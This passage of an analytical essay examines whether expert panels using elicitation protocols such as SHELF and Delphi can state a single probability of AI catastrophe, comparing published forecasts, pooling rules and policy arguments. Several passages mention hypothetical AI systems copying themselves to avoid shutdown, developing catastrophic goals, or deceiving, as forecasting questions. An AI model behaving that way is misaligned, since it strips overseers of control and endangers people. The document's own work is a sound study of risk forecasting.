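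The approach is demanding because experts must judge their confidence as well as their probabilities. It also helps least when the dispute is most severe. Hill's definition includes a top level at which the set contains every probability. If each engineer is certain of their own model at every level below that, their sets overlap only at the top level, and the client learns only that the probability is between 0% and 100%. Confidence aggregation therefore works for incompatible models whose supporters have some doubts, but does little for a panel of experts who won't reconsider their views, whom O'Hagan prefers not to invite.

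### What French would leave out of the probabilities

French, a Bayesian since 1971, goes further and argues that probabilities cannot represent every uncertainty. He quotes Dennis Lindley's 1992 statement that numbers obeying the laws of probability should describe a person's uncertainty about any unknown quantity, and replies that he would dearly like this to be possible.

French's argument starts from the gap between a model and the world. Scientists build models from their ideas about causes and effects, turn observations into data for the model, and interpret its output as a prediction about real events. Each step takes a judgement about how well the model matches the world. French holds that numbers exist only in people's conceptual world, so judgements that connect that world to the external one cannot be numerical. Better models reduce the errors, but something always remains outside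 the analysis.

The argument seems to prove too much. An engineer can bet on whether a dam will fail within a year of the date a model predicts, and this gives a probability for the model's error. French could reply that the engineer is relying on another model, of how wrong such predictions tend to be, and that this model also differs from the world. This reply supports the claim that no analysis covers all its own uncertainties. It does not show that any particular uncertainty, such as which of two paths the water is taking, cannot be given a probability.

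French's practical advice holds even on this weaker reading. He wants scientists to tell users which uncertainties their analysis left out of the posterior. A SHELF record could do the same for the observer by listing the models the group considered and those it dismissed without giving them any probability, and by noting whether the group allowed for a cause nobody had thought of. For the dam, the company would then know whether the 0.003% for the fifth and sixth years came from evidence about the leak or from a list of only two models.

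## Could an expert panel state the observer's distribution for AI catastrophe?

A panel could follow every step of the SHELF protocol and report the probability that a rational impartial observer would give to an AI catastrophe. But some well-informed groups disagree about that probability by a factor of more than a hundred, so the answer would depend mostly on how much weight the panel gave each side. As of October 2026, no SHELF elicitation on AI catastrophe appears to have been published, nor any other elicitation on the subject that used such an observer, although a company or a ministry may have run one privately.

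### What panels have estimated so far

Recent structured elicitations on AI risk have used individual judgements and summary statistics instead of an agreed distribution. One of the largest, the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. Over three rounds, the experts spread their probability across five levels of harm. The published figures are panel means, or equal-weight linear pools. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development.

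*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. The results are usually medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% probability by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

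Other studies ask narrower questions and use the IDEA protocol, in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) showed cybersecurity experts the hardest test problem that a hypothetical language model could solve, then asked how likely a criminal group with access to that model would be to develop and deploy malware successfully. Repeating this with harder problems links test scores to risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same protocol to every parameter of a risk model and takes the median of the first estimates to limit the influence of outliers. Neither study asks the experts to reach a consensus.

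*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the human experts with language models. Such a panel is easy to rerun when the evidence changes. But the models were presumably trained on the same public debate, so their agreement would add little independent evidence about catastrophe.

The highest recent figures come from a survey without discussion rounds. In February 2026, people invited to a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34.1%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. These people mostly work on such risks because they already think them serious, so the survey doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe.

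| Source | Event | Deadline | Summary | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same | 2100 | Median | 10% |
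| Survey of AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median and mean | 25% and 34.1% |

These panels are hard to reconcile even on milder events. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel gave 21.5% to a far deadlier class of event, from one kind of risk alone, by about the same date. The Delphi figure may be higher partly because it is a mean, which a few high answers can raise, and because the study also counted intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. An observer who had heard both panels would still have trouble accepting both numbers.

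### Eight weeks of argument

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, AI experts thought extinction from AI this century much more likely than did superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records at predicting events. The median superforecaster put the probability at 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues quote about 3% from the same tournament, which is almost certainly the experts' figure. Neither group persuaded the other much, although both had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

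*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, then examined the reasons for this disagreement. The study brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks. The 11 concerned participants were all experts on AI or its risks, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community, a movement that takes these risks seriously.

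For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions due to be resolved by about 2030 whose answers would most change their views on catastrophe.

The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 167. In many cases, even these changes had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

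Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different near-term predictions don't seem to explain it either. The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

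The groups even agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field
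- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Moderate differences on each step can multiply into a very large difference overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a concerned participant gives the four steps towards catastrophe probabilities of 80%, 70%, 60% and 60%, while a skeptic gives them 30%, 10%, 20% and 20%. The products are about 20% and 0.12%. The two groups could therefore differ by a factor of about 170 overall without differing by more than a factor of seven on any step.

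Different starting assumptions lay behind the four points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The additive panel had the same problem, in that two reasonable observers chose different records as their guide. The groups also disagreed about arguments with many theoretical steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor basis for forecasts.

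The study shows that argument didn't close the gap in 2023, when these forecasts were made, but not whether the evidence of the following three years would have closed it.

### Turning 20% and 0.12% into one number

Suppose a panel had to state one probability for the observer from those two medians. An equal-weight linear pool gives 10.1%, and an equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 1.7%. Changing the weights matters even more than changing the formula:

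| Weight on the concerned group's view | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

The linear result is almost exactly 20% multiplied by the weight on that forecast, so the skeptics' number hardly affects it. If the skeptics had said 0.012%, a tenth of their actual figure, the equal-weight linear result would still be about 10%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. That sensitivity is awkward too, because few people can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 800 from one of 1 in 8,000.

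The observer would not have to use either formula, but would still need to judge how likely each group was to be right. If the groups' estimates represent two rival models, the linear column gives the observer's probability for a given weighting. That probability depends mostly on the weights, and neither group gives the other's estimate much weight. A skeptic who thought there was even a 10% chance that 20% was the right figure should have given a probability of at least 2%. The median skeptic stayed at 0.12%, which implies a weight of at most 0.6% on the concerned group's estimate. A concerned participant who gave the skeptics' figure half the weight would need to give the other half to a figure of about 40% to keep an overall estimate of 20%.

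Headcounts can't determine the weight either. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people for each group because they wanted to study a disagreement, so the equal numbers don't reflect how expert opinion is divided.

The weight matters much less when the question covers the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including AI halving the population or making life very bad. On that question, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so a linear pool with any weight between 10% and 90% would be between 31% and 39%. But the two groups disagreed about timing, which matters for policy. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. A government deciding what to do this decade would learn little from a probability that the two groups agree on only because it covers a thousand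 years.

### Experts who will revise

The 2023 participants listened to each other, as SHELF asks, but hardly changed their views. That may be normal for people who have publicly committed to a theory. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated.

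However, SHELF experts need not change their own beliefs, and Rosenberg and colleagues never asked what an observer could reasonably believe. A skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% might accept that a listener with no prior commitment would reach 3% after hearing the arguments, and a concerned participant might accept the same figure. This is more plausible because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments. But each group might instead describe an observer who had found its own arguments more convincing, and nobody has tested which would happen.

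In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan advises having people with immovable opinions submit their views in writing instead of attending. This is sensible when one stubborn person would disrupt a panel of six, but on AI catastrophe it could exclude many of the people who have studied the question longest.

Excluding stubborn experts could also decide the answer. If the organiser leaves out the firmest people on both sides, those remaining will tend to be moderates, and their middling figure will partly reflect who was invited. If the organiser judges only one side stubborn, the result will move towards the other. Stubbornness has no neutral measure here. The concerned group moved 250 times as far as the skeptics in percentage points, but its odds fell by a quarter while the skeptics' odds rose by a fifth. The rule protects the workshop's ability to agree, but it doesn't ensure that the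 observer is impartial.

An organiser who follows the advice should at least apply it equally to both sides, publish the written submissions, and explain who was left out. Like the second panel suggested for the two engineers, the remaining panel would know less than the people whose views it was weighing.

O'Hagan also advises against inviting experts who naturally defer to another member of the panel, which may be difficult in a small field. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer's change of mind would signal new evidence, but social pressure would produce much the same result.

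### An agreed event and a shared dossier

A SHELF elicitation doesn't start until every expert accepts a precise definition of the quantity. People who discuss "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an AI disaster, often skip this step. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

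Rosenberg and colleagues show that a panel can define catastrophe precisely. They counted human extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. This removes the ambiguity about severity, although nobody will ever check whether a collapse lasts that long.

Causation is harder to define. In the 2026 forecasts, some experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the routes that don't depend on AI as large, separate risks. Two experts could therefore assign the same probability to a pandemic or war and still disagree about the probability of an *AI* catastrophe. A facilitator would need to decide in advance whether, for example, a war counts if AI gave bad advice to the generals who started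 it.

A shared dossier is easier to produce but might not help much, because much of it would be arguments about systems that don't exist yet. The concerned group would treat a careful multi-step argument as evidence, while the skeptics wanted real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The dossier could include both, along with the histories of slow change and of extinct mammals, but it wouldn't establish how much each should count.

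It would also need a date and regular revision. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile system failure. A dossier helps prevent this only if it presents the latest incident alongside older and less dramatic evidence.

### A facilitator who can challenge

Several of the facilitator's usual tools don't work on a single yes-or-no event. The facilitator can't change the type of question between rounds to discourage haggling, because both rounds ask for the probability of catastrophe. The facilitator also can't compare the spread of the group's answer with that of the private opinions, because a single probability has no spread. If the group settled on 3%, the facilitator would have no outward sign of whether its members had reasoned or bargained.

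The betting test also fails, because nobody could collect winnings after extinction. Under the test, someone who believes extinction has a 20% chance should prefer a bet on it to a bet on drawing the single red ball from a bag of twenty, which has a 5% chance. But anyone sensible would bet on the ball, since they could collect those winnings.

The facilitator could recover some of these tools through elaboration, which splits the question into steps. The four long-run disagreements are a natural place to start. The panel would state the observer's probability for each step, given that the earlier ones had happened, and the facilitator could ask for the reasons behind each probability. Experts on AI training and on pandemics could then each concentrate on the step they know.

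Splitting the question into steps also changes the answer. With the invented probabilities above, averaging the two sides at each step gives 55%, 40%, 40% and 40%, which multiply to 3.5%. Averaging their final answers gives 10.1%. The 3.5% figure assumes that the observer's doubts about the four steps are unrelated. If being wrong about one step makes one side more likely to be wrong about the others, the observer's figure should be higher. The panel would have to judge how strongly the errors are linked, and it has no data on that either.

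### Are such probabilities fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are not reliable enough for policymakers to use. Axios reports that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. If these critics are right, attributing such an estimate to a rational, impartial observer gives a guess more authority than it should have.

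In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) offers a more constructive version of this criticism. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees only one star in six sides, so your Belief in a star, in his technical sense, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents your ignorance, which you could not show with a single probability such as 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

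Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that sum to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is C/(C + N). The concerned group's initial 25% could come from people who think they know everything relevant (C = 0.25, N = 0.75, I = 0) or from people who think they know almost nothing (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996). A policymaker might well react differently to the two.

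Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. A SHELF facilitator could easily add both questions. But Lohn's methods of combining the answers don't solve the problem of weights. Suppose the two groups ended the 2023 study at 20% and 0.12%, with no ignorance. Dempster's rule, which multiplies their certainties and discards the contradictions, gives 0.03%, lower than either group's figure. Yager's rule, which counts the contradictions as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.02% and a Plausibility of 20%. If the analyst treats the rest of each group's probability as ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 20% and a Plausibility of 100%.

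Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results. Both rules also assume independent evidence, but the two groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing together, so their evidence isn't independent. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, he suggests a form of logarithmic pooling. With no ignorance and equal weights, this gives the 1.7% calculated above.

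Defenders of these probabilities reply that decisions imply them anyway. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and a government will pay $1 million to save a life. If the risk is 20%, the measure saves an expected 160 million lives and is worth up to $160 trillion. If the risk is 0.12%, it saves an expected 960,000 lives and is worth up to $960 billion. The government should therefore buy the measure at either risk if it costs $500 billion, but at $5 trillion only if the risk is above about 0.6%. A government that accepts the other assumptions and still rejects the $5 trillion measure is implicitly giving the concerned group's estimate less than about 2.5% of the weight in a linear pool.

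One of the skeptics in the 2023 study similarly argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of a disaster that kills 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". If many decisions are like this, policymakers don't need an exact figure from the observer.

The critics can reasonably reply that the claim that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth is as uncertain as the risk itself, and that the two groups disagree about how well society can respond. If the measure cuts the risk by only a thousandth, the $500 billion is worth spending only when the risk is above about 6%, and the groups' figures again lead to opposite decisions. The defenders are right that a government has to act on some rough judgement of the risk, but that doesn't make a panel's 3% reliable enough to settle a close decision. A panel that reports such a figure should show how it changes with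 the weight.

Some researchers want more elicitation despite these problems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats experts' probabilities as degrees of belief that analysts can update when new test results arrive. Beard (2024) presents a review of 67 published claims about existential risks. The review found no single best way to quantify these risks but favored wider use of Delphi and related methods. Structured methods make it easier to see where a number came from, but they can't provide a track record for an event that has never happened.

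### Questions that could be scored

A panel can build a track record on narrower questions whose answers will be known within a few years, and the 2026 forecasts include several. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, or $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A SHELF group could state the observer's distribution for any of these, and all its usual safeguards would work for cybercrime losses, because the answer is a quantity with a range.

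These questions need wording as careful as questions about catastrophe do. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released them. Forecasts that depend on a scenario can be scored only if that scenario comes true, and nobody will know until 2030 whether progress was slow or rapid.

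Good scores on such questions would show that a panel can describe a well-calibrated observer for near-term developments, but they would be weaker evidence about which group is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI and still disagreed about extinction. When both groups make the same prediction, its success can't favor either group. Suppose they differ on only two independent questions, and on each the concerned group gave the correct outcome 60% and the skeptics gave it 50%. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, which raises the concerned group's weight from 50% to 59% and the linear pool from 10.1% to 11.9%. The observer would also have to assume that accuracy about 2030 carries over to 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute regards as an open question.

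The most useful narrow questions are probably those that directly test the disputed steps. The skeptics said they would revise their estimates if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and the concerned group would worry less if years of further progress produced none. A panel could estimate the probability that an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown in a named test by a fixed date. It could also record in advance how much the observer's probability of catastrophe should change after each possible result.
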